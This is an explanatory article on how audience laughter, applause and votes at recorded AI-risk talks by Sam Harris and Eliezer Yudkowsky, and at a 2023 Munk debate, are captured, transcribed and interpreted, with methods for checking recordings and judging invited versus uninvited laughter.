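# Audience laughter, applause and live polls in recorded AI risk talks and debates

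## Room reactions and how they reach the record

Talks and debates about the dangers of artificial intelligence mostly survive as video, which records the audience as well as the speaker. People in the hall laugh, clap, boo, stand up, raise their hands and sometimes vote. Anyone studying how people received a warning about AI can therefore use these immediate reactions as well as what critics wrote afterwards. But some reactions are lost in recording, editing, transcription or software processing before anyone studies them.

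Speakers who warn of AI risk in this sense say that companies are building AI systems that do more and more of people's mental work, and that some researchers expect systems that will do nearly all of it better than people can. They say nobody has a reliable way to give such a system the aims its makers intend. They warn that a system with other aims and superhuman abilities could take control of the future from humans, or kill everyone, without any malice. They do not mean job losses, biased decisions or fake videos, although those subjects often come up at the same events.

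Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and philosopher, gave one of the best-known talks on AI risk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, at TEDSummit in Banff, Canada, in June 2016. TED, the organiser, films short talks and puts them online. Harris argued that people will build superhuman machines and have not begun to grapple with the problem of creating something that may treat people the way people treat ants. The audience laughed several times during the talk.

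Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke at TED's main conference in Vancouver in April 2023. TED had invited him a few days earlier, and he had six minutes and no slides. He had worked since 2001 on how to shape the preferences of a powerful artificial mind so that it does not kill everyone, and he told the audience he considered himself to have failed. He said he expected everyone to die. The best proposal he could offer was an international ban on large training runs, the huge computations that produce the most capable AI models. People laughed at points where viewers still disagree about whether he was joking, and many stood to applaud at the end.

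The third case is a debate held before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall, Toronto, on 22 June 2023. Four researchers debated the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat (a threat to humanity's survival). Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists Yoshua Bengio of Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and Max Tegmark of MIT in favour, with Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute against. The audience voted before and after the debate, which gives a numerical measure of its reaction.

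### Reactions, votes and three audiences

A room reaction is anything the audience in the room does during a talk or debate that someone can hear, see or count, such as laughing, applauding, booing, standing, raising hands or voting. A reaction mark is a note such as "(Laughter)" or "(Applause)" in a transcript or a video's caption file.

Laughter is invited when it follows something the speaker worded and delivered as a joke, and uninvited when the speaker gave no sign of joking. Both terms describe what the speaker did, not whether the people laughing felt amused, nervous, scornful or friendly. The evidence for choosing between the two terms is often a pause or a raised eyebrow, which transcripts rarely include.

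In a before-and-after vote, the audience votes on the motion at the start of the debate and again at the end. The swing is the change in a side's share of the vote, in percentage points. Many debates name the side with the larger gain the winner, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. For example, if 60 out of 100 people support a motion at the start and 55 support it at the end, the opposing side gains 5 points and wins. Those 5 points are the net change. The gross change, which is the share of people who switched sides in either direction, cannot be calculated from the totals. Five people may have left the supporting side and none joined it, or 15 may have left and 10 joined, in which case a quarter of the audience switched. A show of hands is a less precise, informal poll in which someone estimates the result by eye.

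Writers who use this material easily confuse three audiences. One is the people in the room, who bought a ticket or got an invitation. They react together, and one person's laugh sets off another's.

Later viewers far outnumber the people in the hall, and they watch on their own, often years afterwards. One stored copy of TED's page for Harris shows 6,197,515 views, though one person can account for several views, and a view does not mean that someone watched to the end. These viewers also hear the hall laugh, and laughter on a soundtrack cues their reactions, as it does in a sitcom.

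The public includes everyone who never saw the video. Measuring public opinion takes a representative survey, in which the pollster samples or weights respondents to match a whole population. Public reception is how people beyond the room, both later viewers and the wider public, understood, judged and acted on a message. A laugh at TEDSummit is direct evidence about some of the people there. Using it to support the claim that "people used to laugh at AI risk" requires showing that the TEDSummit audience resembled other audiences and was laughing at the warning.

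### From the hall to the recording

The speaker at a filmed talk usually wears a small microphone close to the mouth, which picks up the voice far more strongly than laughter or applause from people ten or thirty metres away. To record the audience, the sound crew can place other microphones near the seats, and an engineer then decides how much of their sound to blend with the voice. The engineer may also turn them down while the speaker talks and back up for the applause.

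The loudness of a laugh on a recording depends on the mix as much as on the crowd. A laugh from the whole hall may sound faint if the engineer kept the audience microphones low, and three people sitting near a microphone may sound like thirty. Producers seldom publish the microphone positions and mix settings, and without them nobody can tell from the loudness of a laugh how many people laughed.

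An editor who tightens a pause or cuts a false start can then shorten or remove a laugh without meaning to hide anything. Audience shots can also mislead. A shot of smiling faces may come from another minute of the talk, since the editor picks from several cameras and mostly needs a shot that fits. A continuous wide shot is better evidence because it shows the speaker and the front rows at the same moment.

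TED's *editing your work* describes a caption editor that shows volunteer subtitlers the sound as a waveform, with an orange line at each cut in the footage. A cut may only be a change of camera, so the line shows volunteers where to listen closely but doesn't prove that anything was deleted.

### What transcribers write down

Most people who look for laughter search a transcript, so what they find depends a good deal on the rules transcribers follow. TED's volunteers can learn the job from *How to transcribe*, a short tutorial video hosted by the subtitling website Amara. Under its rules, transcribers mark laughter, music and applause in parentheses, and describe any other sound only if it is essential to understanding the talk.

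Laughter and applause are therefore more likely to be recorded than other reactions. Transcribers mark a gasp, groan or murmur only if they judge it essential, and the scheme has no mark for silence, which may be how a frightened audience responds. A count of the marks in a talk about human extinction will over-represent amusement and approval.

The same tutorial has transcribers leave out slips of the tongue and tidy up sentences in which the speaker changes course. This is sensible for subtitles, but it can remove the cause of a laugh. If a speaker stumbles over a word while giving a warning and the audience laughs, the transcript may show the warning without the stumble, followed by "(Laughter)", which looks like uninvited laughter at the warning itself.

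In a bachelor's thesis on how volunteers subtitle TED talks, Herman (2016) summarised the written rules at the time and noted the odd rule that subtitlers do not mark applause at the beginning of a video. A TED transcript with no opening applause therefore doesn't show that the audience gave the speaker a cool welcome. The rules also favour sounds that the speaker refers to, so subtitlers are more likely to mark laughter if the speaker remarks on it.

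Caption timing rules also affect which laughter is marked. TED's caption editor flags any caption that is shorter than one second, longer than seven, or overlaps another. To mark a half-second titter, a transcriber has to use some of the time given to the speech around it. Laughter under the speaker's voice can't have a separate caption without overlap, though the transcriber can add a note to the speech caption. Marking laughter is much easier when the speaker waits for it to finish. Speakers are more likely to wait when they invited the laughter, since someone who has just told a joke usually leaves room for the response. Uninvited laughter often comes mid-sentence. If transcribers follow the rules in the easiest way, they will therefore mark invited laughter more reliably than uninvited laughter.

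The tutorial's rule for long applause is to show the note for the first three seconds and then indicate where the sound ends. A reader who judges the length of the applause by how long the note stays on screen will mistake a thirty-second ovation for a three-second one.

In a caption file from a TED session with its volunteer translators, hosted on Amara, a translator says "Hi!" in a caption that ends at 1 minute 42.250 seconds. "(Laughter)" runs from 1:42.275 to 1:43.524, and the presenter's next line begins at 1:43.549. The mark lasts about 1.25 seconds and fills almost the entire gap between the two lines of speech. It is a good guide to where the laugh occurred but a weak measure of its length, since the laugh may have continued under the presenter's words. The file also doesn't record how many people laughed.

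Stagetext, a British organisation that promotes captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing audiences, has a more informative convention than TED. Its *Digital subtitling Guidelines* (2024) put audience noise in round brackets with its source, as in "( AUDIENCE LAUGHTER )", and sounds inside the play or video in square brackets. TED's "(Laughter)" could mean that the audience, the host or the speaker laughed.

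Who types a mark such as "(Laughter)" depends on the event. According to TED's *learning the basics*, TED supplies the original transcript for every talk at its own conferences. Volunteers transcribe talks from TEDx events, which local organisers run independently, and may start from automatically generated text. TED tells even its senior volunteers never to amend the transcripts it supplies, so only TED's staff can correct a wrong or missing mark in a main-stage talk. Translators work from the original line by line, so "(Laughter)" at the same spot in twenty languages is still one person's observation.

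Transcription rules can be entirely different outside TED. Organisers of debates and panels often buy transcripts from commercial firms such as Rev. Under Rev's *Style Guide References*, a standard transcript leaves out laughter, while the verbatim version, which costs extra, marks it as "(laughs)" or "(laughing)". Neither version includes applause, so a transcript would not show whether a debate ended in a standing ovation or in silence. Comparing the number of marks in a TED transcript with the number in a commercial one therefore compares their style guides rather than their audiences' reactions.

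### What software writes down

YouTube has made automatic captions since 2009, but for years they concentrated on speech. In March 2017 Google added captions for applause, music and laughter. In *Adding Sound Effect Information to YouTube Captions*, Chaudhuri (2017) explained that the engineers started with these three because they were among the sounds human captioners noted most often, and because each is fairly unambiguous, whereas a ring could come from a bell, an alarm or a phone.

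The system that Chaudhuri described is separate from the speech recogniser. A neural network moves through the audio in small steps, 100 per second, and at each step uses a short stretch of audio to estimate the probability that each of the three sounds is present. Captions based directly on these estimates would flicker, so Google smoothed the estimates with a modified version of the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the most likely sequence of hidden states behind noisy measurements. Here each sound has two states, on and off, and the algorithm turns the probabilities into unbroken stretches of "laughter" and "no laughter". A final filter removes any stretch shorter than a set minimum.

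Raising the minimum keeps more coughs and stray noises from being marked as laughs, so more of the remaining marks are right, but the software also misses more real laughs, starting with the short ones. Chaudhuri reported another weakness that matters for lectures. The training clips were loosely labeled, so a clip labeled "laugh" usually contained speech as well, and the network had trouble telling the two apart. Like human transcribers, the software had difficulty with laughter under a speaker's voice.

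A correct sound caption may still appear in the wrong place. Google tested several layouts with a small group of users, including one that showed sound captions only at the end of a sentence or in a pause, even if the sound came mid-sentence. With that layout, a laugh at the third word would look like a reaction to the whole sentence. Chaudhuri did not say which layout Google adopted. He reported that wrong sound captions did not spoil the experience in roughly half the cases. Viewers can tolerate such errors, but they make a count of laughs unreliable.

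Google may have changed the system in the nine years since, so Chaudhuri's account is a better guide to the kinds of error than to how often they occur now. The account also implies that an automatic caption track YouTube made for a video uploaded in 2016, the year of Harris's talk, would predate the laughter detector.

Other speech recognition programs, depending on their settings, may transcribe only the words and leave out all audience sound. The web standards body W3C recommends transcribing relevant non-speech sound along with the speech. W3C's *Transcribing Audio to Text* warns that automatic text often differs from the audio in ways that change the meaning, for example by dropping the word "not". Someone who relies on raw machine text can therefore misjudge both the audience's reaction and the sentence that prompted it.

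### The versions of Yudkowsky's talk

Yudkowsky's appearance at TED lasted about ten minutes, and it left at least two recordings and several transcripts that disagree about the audience.

The live recording of Yudkowsky's TED talk was first available to paying viewers on the conference website. Within weeks, a TEDx channel in India posted it on YouTube, apparently by accident. The video was then made private, but someone had already saved a copy elsewhere. Because of the channel, some viewers mistook the talk for a TEDx talk and judged it accordingly, until others pointed out that Yudkowsky was on the programme of the main conference. Part of the argument in comments from those weeks is therefore about whether it was a TEDx talk.

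TED later released the official version as *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* and lists it at 10 minutes 32 seconds. That is long enough for the six-minute talk and the interview that followed.

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, produced one widely read transcript, which does not mark audience reactions. A reader relying on it alone would think the audience sat silently through a talk predicting that everyone would die, and did not applaud at the end. People who watched the early recording described laughter at several points and an enthusiastic standing ovation. The transcript's introduction mentions both recordings but does not say which one was transcribed, which hardly matters for the words but might for the audience reactions.

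A second transcript covers the interview. Its maker cleaned up YouTube's automatically generated text by hand. It has "(Applause)" after Yudkowsky's closing thanks, but at least one copy goes straight from the thanks to the host's first question, so the mark was lost in an edit or in the copying. Such marks are easily lost because software and people who want clean text tend to remove anything in brackets.

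Later, the same transcript has a note that no sound detector could have produced. The host asks how likely some scenario is, and Yudkowsky asks whether he means the part about the AIs being smarter than he is. Absolutely, he says. The transcriber then adds that he pulled a face and that the audience laughed. If the note said only "(Laughter)", a reader would look for the joke in the words alone. The fuller note gives a visible cause for the laugh, and so a reason to class it as invited. But it is one viewer's description, and another might have described the face differently or left it out.

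Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the audience sound in the two recordings, so whether it differs remains an open question. No known source reports that TED removed or lowered any laughter in the later, polished version. People remember nervous titters in the early version, but those memories may have become exaggerated in the retelling, and a change in loudness could come from a different mix. Comparing the two soundtracks at the same sentence, and checking them against TED's own transcript, would settle the question.

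### Checking a recording

The following order of work suits any of the talks and debates mentioned above.

1. Find the earliest version. Search for live streams, conference copies and reposts as well as the official release, and write down the running time, the channel and the upload date of each. If one version is shorter, find out where the missing seconds were before building anything on a quiet passage. Give every timestamp together with the version it belongs to. The interview transcript of Yudkowsky's talk puts the first question at 5:42 of "the video", which is little help when there are two.

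2. Find out who or what made the transcript, and under which rules. A missing mark in a TED transcript is weak evidence of silence. In a Whisper text, or in a standard transcript from Rev, it is no evidence at all.

3. Listen to the whole recording, including the stretches without marks. For each reaction note when it begins and ends, whether the speaker was still talking, and what the speaker had just said or done. Go by the spoken words, since the transcript may have lost a stumble. A second listener who has not seen the first one's notes will catch some laughs that the first imagined and others that the first missed.

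4. Watch the picture for cuts. Use faces as evidence only where the speaker and the audience share a shot, or where an unbroken soundtrack ties them together.

5. Write down what nobody can recover. This normally includes the number of people who laughed and the settings of the audience microphones. For Yudkowsky's talk it includes, until someone compares the two soundtracks, whether the official release carries the same laughter as the early one.

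## Finding what each laugh responds to in Sam Harris's 2016 TED talk

The next step after checking the recording and transcript is to match each reaction to what prompted it. Harris's talk suits a first attempt because his jokes are easy to recognise and TED's transcript marks only eight reactions. The method is to list the reaction marks in order and note beside each one the words just before it, the target (who or what the joke mocks) and any sign that the speaker wanted a laugh. The table does this for the timed transcript on a website that republishes TED's captions.

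| Time | Mark | Last words before it | Target | Signs of an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:20 | Laughter | "Justin Bieber becoming president of the United States?" | A pop star in the White House | Absurd last item after nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid |
| 6:57 | Laughter | "And then we have a chicken." | Human pride in human intelligence | Comic drop from the mathematician John von Neumann to "you and me" to a chicken |
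| 7:00 | Laughter | "Sorry, a chicken." | The same | Mock apology |
| 7:05 | Laughter | "more depressing than it needs to be" | Harris's own gloomy talk | Joke about himself, straight after two laughs |
| 9:02 | Laughter | "the whole world could be like Burning Man" | A life of leisure, and people who go to that desert festival | Running list of Frisbee, massages, LSD and odd clothes |
| 10:38 | Laughter | "don't worry your pretty little head about it" | AI researchers who say the danger is far off | Parody of a condescending voice |
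| 12:36 | Laughter | "before you stick it inside your head" | People who would make AI safe by implanting it in the brain | Deliberate understatement |
| 14:21 | Applause | "Thank you very much." | None | Customary end of a talk |

Harris worded all seven lines as jokes, so the laughs all count as invited unless the video shows something odd in his delivery. The last two jokes mock people who offer reassurance about AI.

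The website is a mirror, so its marks need checking. A second copy of Harris's transcript, on a Japanese site that sets it beside Japanese subtitles, has the same eight marks in the same places. A copying error is therefore unlikely, but the second copy isn't independent evidence, since both sites reproduce TED's English text. The mirror is also probably old. It shows 5,024,015 views, over a million fewer than a stored copy of TED's own page for Harris, and would lack any corrections TED made in between. Anyone citing the marks should first compare them with the transcript on TED's page.

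### What the caption times measure

The mirror prints times in minutes and seconds, and also gives each caption a start time and length in milliseconds. The printed times are about 12 seconds later than the caption times. For example, the Bieber laugh has a printed time of 2:20, but its caption starts at 128.24 seconds, or 2:08. TED's opening titles probably explain the difference. With those 12 seconds added, the applause caption ends at 14:27, which is the full length of the video according to the subtitling page for Harris's talk. The caption ends because the video ends, so its five-second length doesn't show how long people clapped.

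Together the seven laughter captions last 12.06 seconds, about 1.4 per cent of the video, but this figure depends heavily on the caption layout. Every laughter caption starts exactly 24 milliseconds after the previous speech caption ends, and four of the seven end exactly 24 milliseconds before the next caption starts. Real laughter would not be so regular, so either the subtitler or the software fitted the captions end to end. A laugh that broke out before Harris had finished his sentence would therefore get the same start time as one that came a moment later.

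After the other three laughs, at 2:20, 7:05 and 9:02, the transcript has gaps of 2.2, 1.1 and 1.8 seconds with no caption. If people laughed throughout those gaps, the total rises to about 17 seconds. Any laughter while Harris was speaking would add more. The captions support the rough claim that marked laughter takes up a very small part of the talk, but they can't show which joke got the longest laugh.

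### How speakers invite a laugh

To decide that a laugh was invited, we have to find what the speaker did to invite it, which sociologists have studied closely in recordings of ordinary talk. In *Notes on laughter in the pursuit of intimacy*, Jefferson, Sacks and Schegloff treated laughter as an organised activity that people produce together. They also observed that transcripts tend to describe laughs rather than transcribe them. Spelling out each "heh" would show which syllable a laugh started on, which "(Laughter)" on a separate line cannot do.

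Jefferson (1979), in *A technique for inviting laughter and its subsequent acceptance declination*, examined one way a speaker can invite laughter, which is to laugh at the end of an utterance. The listener can then accept or decline the invitation. On a recording of a talk, the equivalent clue is the speaker laughing or grinning at the end of a line, but TED's transcript doesn't record whether Harris did so.

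Harris's talk is more like a lecture than a conversation. In *Humour and Laughter in the Public Lectures of Management Gurus*, Greatbatch and Clark (2003) studied about 14 hours of lectures by four well-known management speakers, Tom Peters, Rosabeth Moss Kanter, Peter Senge and Gary Hamel. They used conversation analysis, which Jefferson and her colleagues had applied to laughter and Phillip Glenn had also used. In this method, the researcher replays a recording many times and notes pauses, stress, pitch, gestures and gaze as well as words. Greatbatch and Clark found that when these audiences collectively showed support for the speaker, they mostly did so by laughing. The speakers prompted this laughter with words and gestures that signalled that a remark was funny and about to end.

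An audience needs the second signal because few people want to laugh alone. Greatbatch and Clark borrowed the sociologist Steven Clayman's distinction between two ways a crowd comes to respond together. If people decide independently, the response starts as a burst and quickly reaches full strength. If they wait to hear what their neighbours do, it starts with a few people and builds. A listener to Harris's talk can note which pattern each laugh resembles. A burst right after "United States?" would suggest that many people got the joke by themselves, while a slow build would leave open how many were just joining in.

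The study is a limited guide to other audiences because its recordings came from commercial training videos, whose producers had good reason to choose passages in which the jokes worked. The cameras also pointed at the audience for only fifteen of the remarks that got a laugh.

Harris's jokes use some of the devices that Greatbatch and Clark listed from earlier work on applause at political conferences, including the list and the puzzle followed by its solution. Before the first laugh, he asks what could stop people from improving their technology, then offers four answers. According to the captions, he pauses for about 0.9 seconds before nuclear war, 1.4 before the pandemic, 1.8 before the asteroid and 2.0 before Justin Bieber. Caption times are approximate, but if these are roughly right, he slows down as he goes, giving the audience time to notice the pattern before he breaks it. The Burning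 Man joke also begins with a question, about what "apes like ourselves" would do all day if machines did the work.

The chicken is harder to follow in the English transcript. "And then we have a chicken" is mildly funny, but "Sorry, a chicken" makes no sense as a correction, since it repeats the same animal. In the Japanese subtitles, Harris apologises and says that the chicken is *around here*, so he must have been correcting its position on a picture of the scale. He then adds that he has no reason to make the talk more depressing than necessary. Presumably the chicken first appeared too close to the humans. The second laugh therefore responds to something the audience saw that is missing from the English transcript. When a marked laugh seems to follow nothing funny, checking a translation can help, because the translator may have watched the screen and put the missing detail into words.

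### The sentences without a mark

No laughter mark follows any of Harris's statements of the danger. The marks therefore give no evidence that the audience laughed at the warning. He says at 0:42 that gains in AI could ultimately destroy us, and at 3:33 that a slight divergence between the machines' goals and ours could do so. At 3:53 he describes people annihilating ants that are in the way of a building, and at 4:02 he says machines could treat us with similar disregard. He later mentions mass starvation (9:31) and the making of "some sort of god" (14:11).

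The captions don't prove that the audience was silent, because short laughs often go unmarked. They leave gaps of 1.2 seconds after the line at 3:33 and 1.6 seconds after the one at 4:02, each long enough for a short laugh. Confirming that nobody laughed at the danger requires listening to the recording during those two gaps.

A third gap matters even more, because a laugh there would mean that some people were enjoying a dismissal of the risk. At 10:30 Harris quotes a researcher who compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The transcript marks no laugh in the 1.2 seconds after the quotation. It marks one a few seconds later, after Harris has called this the Silicon Valley way of telling people not to worry their pretty little heads. If that placement is right, the audience was laughing at the dismissal along with Harris.

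That makes the laugh at 10:38 the best, though modest, sign in the talk that some of the audience sided with Harris. People laugh at jokes against their own profession, and a well-timed impression of a patronising voice can amuse someone who thinks the person being mocked has a point.

The three laughs between 6:57 and 7:05 need the most careful interpretation because the jokes are part of the argument. Harris puts people and chickens on one scale to argue that the scale probably extends far beyond people, and that machines will explore the rest of it. Some of the audience may have laughed because the comparison stung. The third joke is about how depressing the talk is, so the people who laughed at it had presumably noticed that it was. This part of the recording is the best place to start looking for signs of unease. A transcript isn't enough to tell nervous laughter from amused laughter,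 though, and Yudkowsky's talk is a better case for studying the difference.

Some lines that sound like jokes have no laughter mark. At 1:18 Harris imagines someone hearing a forecast of global famine and thinking "I like this TED Talk." At 11:21 he uses the run of *The Simpsons* as a unit of time. The audience may have declined these invitations to laugh, in Jefferson's terms, or laughed too briefly for a caption. The seven marks mostly show where Harris's jokes succeeded. They don't show whether the audience believed him, because people could have laughed at the same jokes either way.

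### Laughter marks as data on humour

Computer scientists have used TED's laughter marks on a much larger scale to train programs that recognise humour. Chen and Lee (2017), in *Predicting Audience's Laughter Using Convolutional Neural Network*, collected 1,192 TED transcripts in July 2015. They labelled a sentence "Laughter" if it contained the mark or came immediately before it, which gave them 4,726 sentences. For each one, they picked a sentence without a laugh from the same talk, at most seven sentences away. They trained a neural network to distinguish the two kinds using only the words.

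The network was right 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with 51.0 per cent for random guessing and 52.0 per cent for an older method using hand-designed features. On a separate collection of puns, the same kind of network was right 86.1 per cent of the time. A pun's joke is in its wording, whereas a line in a talk may depend on a pause, a picture or something the speaker said five minutes earlier. A better program might do better with the same sentences, but the result is a reason not to guess from a single sentence whether a room laughed.

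As a rough baseline, the average talk had about four laughter sentences if the 4,726 were all of those in the collection. Harris's talk has seven, which is above average but hardly extraordinary, and Chen and Lee did not adjust for the length or subject of the talks. The count is therefore weak evidence that the TEDSummit audience found AI risk unusually funny.

Later datasets kept the same kind of label and added sound and pictures. The best known is UR-FUNNY (Hasan and colleagues, 2019). *MultiBench* (2021), a collection of test datasets, reports that UR-FUNNY has 8,257 punchlines identified by the laughter mark. The context of each punchline is the sentences before it, back to the previous humorous line or the start of the video. *DeHumor* (2021), which presents a tool for analysing humorous speeches, similarly treats the sentence immediately before a mark as the punchline and everything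 between two punchlines as candidate context.

That rule gives strange results for Harris's talk. The context of the first chicken joke would be everything after the Bieber joke, more than four minutes that include the ants and the line about machines destroying us. The context of the "pretty little head" joke would include starvation and war. A search of such a dataset for laughter in the context of human extinction would return this talk, but only because of how the rule divides the transcript. Someone marking the context by hand can avoid this by going back only to the start of the joke, which for the Bieber line is the question about what could stop progress.

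UR-FUNNY also has only two labels, humorous and not humorous, as *MultiHuSE* (Ogbuka Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat, 2025) points out, so a joke about chickens and a jibe at complacent researchers get the same one. Using the laughter mark as a label for humour also assumes that people laughed because something was funny. This is reasonable for training a joke detector, but not for finding out whether a laugh during a warning was amused, anxious or scornful, because it assumes the answer.

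In *SMILE* (2023), a dataset of laughter in TED talks and sitcoms, annotators sorted laughs into those that come from a release of tension and those that come from feeling superior to someone. The first type was more common in the TED talks and the second in the sitcoms. Harris's joke about his depressing talk fits the first type well, and his two jokes about reassuring people fit the second. However, the annotators had to choose whichever type suited the video better, and they judged why people laughed without ever questioning them.

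Another team reused *SMILE*'s material to have a language model explain jokes and ran into the chicken problem. *Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research* (2026) reports that some examples depended on an image or cue that nobody could recover from the transcript.

### Harris's argument about fun

Before the first marked laugh, Harris predicted that most people in the room would find his subject "kind of cool" rather than frightening, and told them that this response was "part of the problem". He then asked them to imagine a talk, which nobody would enjoy, that convinced them their grandchildren would probably live through a famine. He argued that an AI catastrophe is fun to think about because it resembles science fiction, so people, including him, fail to respond to it with the appropriate emotion.

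The seven laughs follow jokes that Harris made, so they don't prove his claim about how people feel about AI risk. He told no jokes about the famine, so the talk doesn't allow a fair comparison between reactions to the two subjects. Laughing at a joke is also different from enjoying a topic or dismissing a risk, though the three are easy to confuse on a recording.

The recording can show that people laughed at a joke, provided that the speaker set one up and the laugh came at the right moment. Finding out whether they enjoyed the topic would take a questionnaire after the talk, or a record of which talks people chose to attend when they had alternatives. An audience can enjoy the jokes and hate the subject, which may be why speakers on grim subjects tell jokes. ESRC's *Management gurus have the last laugh* (2001), a press release from the British research council that funded Greatbatch and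 Clark, makes a similar point about management speakers, that those who get laughs can deliver uncomfortable messages without alienating their audience, though this doesn't mean that they convince it.

Dismissing a risk means judging it too unlikely, too distant or too small to act on. To detect that, you would have to ask people before and after the talk how likely they thought the danger was and what they would give up to reduce it, and preferably check later what they did. Harris's own case shows that finding a risk fun doesn't always mean dismissing it, since he said he couldn't summon the right emotion but still took the risk seriously enough to give a talk about it. His claim is better understood as a claim that people could accept the argument and still not feel enough urgency to act. He returned to this near the end with an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If aliens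 announced that they would arrive in 50 years, Harris said, people would feel more urgency than they do about AI.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that enjoyment causes that lack of urgency. Both could have the same cause, such as having no past AI catastrophe to picture, whereas most people have seen photographs of famine. Enjoyment might even help, because people spend longer on problems they like thinking about. Some viewers took the point about emotion as Harris meant it. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a write-up for the Future of Life Institute, opens with the missing emotional response and doesn't mention the laughter. But the institute works to reduce risks of this kind, so its reaction is a poor guide to how other viewers responded.

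A direct test would use four versions of a short talk, about either AI or famine and with or without similar jokes. Each viewer would watch one version at random, rate how much they enjoyed the subject, how likely they thought the disaster was and how urgent it felt, and then have a chance to give time or money. If Harris is right, viewers will enjoy the AI talk more than the famine talk even without jokes, and among viewers who rate the disasters equally likely, those who saw the AI talk will give less. If the jokes raise enjoyment but don't change giving, audience laughter is a poor measure of the problem he described.

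## Judging ambiguous laughter in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TED talk

Harris's jokes are easy to find even in a transcript. Yudkowsky's talk is harder to judge because several of his sentences are structured like jokes but describe something terrible, and viewers who heard the audience laugh disagreed about why.

The conference opened on Monday 17 April 2023, and Yudkowsky learned only on the Friday before that he needed to be there. Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) calls him a "very late add" to the programme. Wait But Why's *Doing a TED Talk* (2016) is a first-person account by a speaker who had about six months, from his invitation in August 2015 to his talk the following February.

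Yudkowsky spoke fourth in a session on AI. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had demonstrated new features of ChatGPT, and then two researchers, Yejin Choi and Gary Marcus, had criticised such systems. In *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI*, Leberecht (2023), who attended, puts the audience at 1,800 and describes many of them as staunch technology optimists. MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*, by a reporter who was also in the hall, describes the audience as a little anxious before the session began. Readers will tend to hear the laughter as disbelief if they start from Leberecht's description and as nervousness if they start from MediaPost's.

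### Where people laughed

Viewers' transcripts tie only one laugh to particular words, and it comes during the interview. The host asked how likely it really was that a superhuman AI would find a way to kill people that Yudkowsky couldn't foresee. Yudkowsky replied, "That they're smarter than I am? Absolutely," and pulled a face. After the laugh, the host said that he hadn't meant the part about being smarter, and asked why an AI without envy or anger would want to kill people.

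Yudkowsky's words, like his facial expression, suggest that he was inviting laughter, since he answered a question nobody had asked, at his own expense. The joke also repeats his warning, because he was afraid of a machine that would make him look stupid. Someone could laugh at his expression and still dislike the thought of such a machine.

People who watched the early recording mentioned laughter at several points in the six-minute talk itself but gave no times. Finding those points requires listening to the talk alongside TED's transcript. These are the lines to check first, in the order he spoke them.

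| Words | Form of the line | What a laugh there would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "suddenly told on Friday that I needed to be here" | Answer to his own question about how fast AI is moving | An ordinary opening joke |
| "I consider myself to have failed." | Blunt ending to an account of two decades' work | Surprise, or a belief that he was being modest |
| "until they inexplicably start working" | Comic deflation of AI engineering | Amusement at the engineers |
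| "marching robot armies with glowing red eyes" | Film cliché that he raises in order to reject it | Amusement at the cliché |
| "ha-ha, whoops, that sure didn't work" | Imitation of a careless scientist | Amusement at the imitation |
| "but joking about it" | Twist at the end of a sentence about leaders of the field | Agreement with the jibe, or embarrassment |
| "we are all going to die" | Plain statement | Nerves or disbelief |
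| "willing to risk a shooting conflict between nations" | Plain statement of policy | Nerves or disbelief |
| "Thank you for coming to my brief TED talk." | Play on a catchphrase that people online put after a rant | Recognition of the catchphrase |

Most of these lines would fit in a funny talk. A listener who has only the impression that people laughed while a man predicted the end of the world could easily be wrong about which lines they laughed at.

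### Four explanations and what they predict

Viewers offered at least four explanations for the laughter. Some heard nervous discomfort, and one of them suggested that when people can't ignore a worry but don't want to act on it, they laugh to reassure themselves that it is ridiculous. Another viewer called the laughs inappropriate and wondered whether the audience was incredulous because its way of thinking was too far from Yudkowsky's to follow him. A third disagreed, saying that the laughs came at moments a normal TED talk would have set up as jokes, and that Yudkowsky, whose talk was unpolished and short on time, hadn't paused to let people finish laughing. A fourth thought he was clearly being humorous at a few points.

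These explanations lead to different expectations about the recording.

| Explanation | When people laugh | How the laugh spreads | What the speaker does | What the audience does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous discomfort | After the gravest statements, or at any excuse soon after them | A few scattered people, at low volume | Carries on, perhaps puzzled | Goes quiet and pays attention |
| Disbelief | Right after the most extreme claims | In pockets, perhaps with murmuring | Presses the point or looks stung | Applauds thinly |
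| Joke-shaped line, no pause | At the end of such a line, running into his next words | A quick burst that his voice cuts short | Talks through it | Listens as before |
| Deliberate humour | At the punchline or at a change in his face | A quick burst, much of the hall | Waits, smiles or plays along | Laughs more readily at the next joke |

The timing of the laughter is the easiest prediction to check. If people laughed at the robot armies and the careless scientist but not at the plain statements about death, disbelief becomes a much weaker explanation. Nervousness is weakened less, because a tense audience may wait for a joke before laughing. Laughter right after "we are all going to die" would be much harder to explain as a response to humour.

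The spread of a laugh is harder to judge. Clayman's distinction between a burst and a slow build would help, but microphone placement can make the two hard to tell apart.

The lack of a pause is only weak evidence that Yudkowsky wasn't joking, because a speaker with little time may talk through a laugh he hoped for. In Amara's caption file for Harris's talk, more than four seconds pass between the Justin Bieber line and his next words. Seven waits of that length would have taken about half a minute of Yudkowsky's six.

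It is also hard to tell a deliberate joke from a line that only has the form of one, because the difference depends on what Yudkowsky intended. The way he talks elsewhere slightly supports deliberate humour. In Horgan's interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he imagined a Manhattan Project for AI on an island, with its scientists still working to an unknown deadline, and said he "wouldn't feel relaxed at that point". He meant the answer seriously but phrased it as a dry understatement. Someone who talks like this may not think of his own sentences as either jokes or warnings. He could still say which lines of the TED talk he expected to get a laugh, though the argument over its reception may have affected his memory by now.

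Viewers reported a standing ovation at the end. That would be unlikely if the whole audience had thought Yudkowsky absurd, although the people who stood may not have been the ones who laughed. One viewer saw signs of doubt in the interview, where the host was still asking how an AI could escape from the internet and act in the physical world. This viewer thought Yudkowsky had skipped steps that newcomers needed. But an interviewer's job includes asking what a sceptic would ask, so the questions are weak evidence of what 1,800 other people believed.

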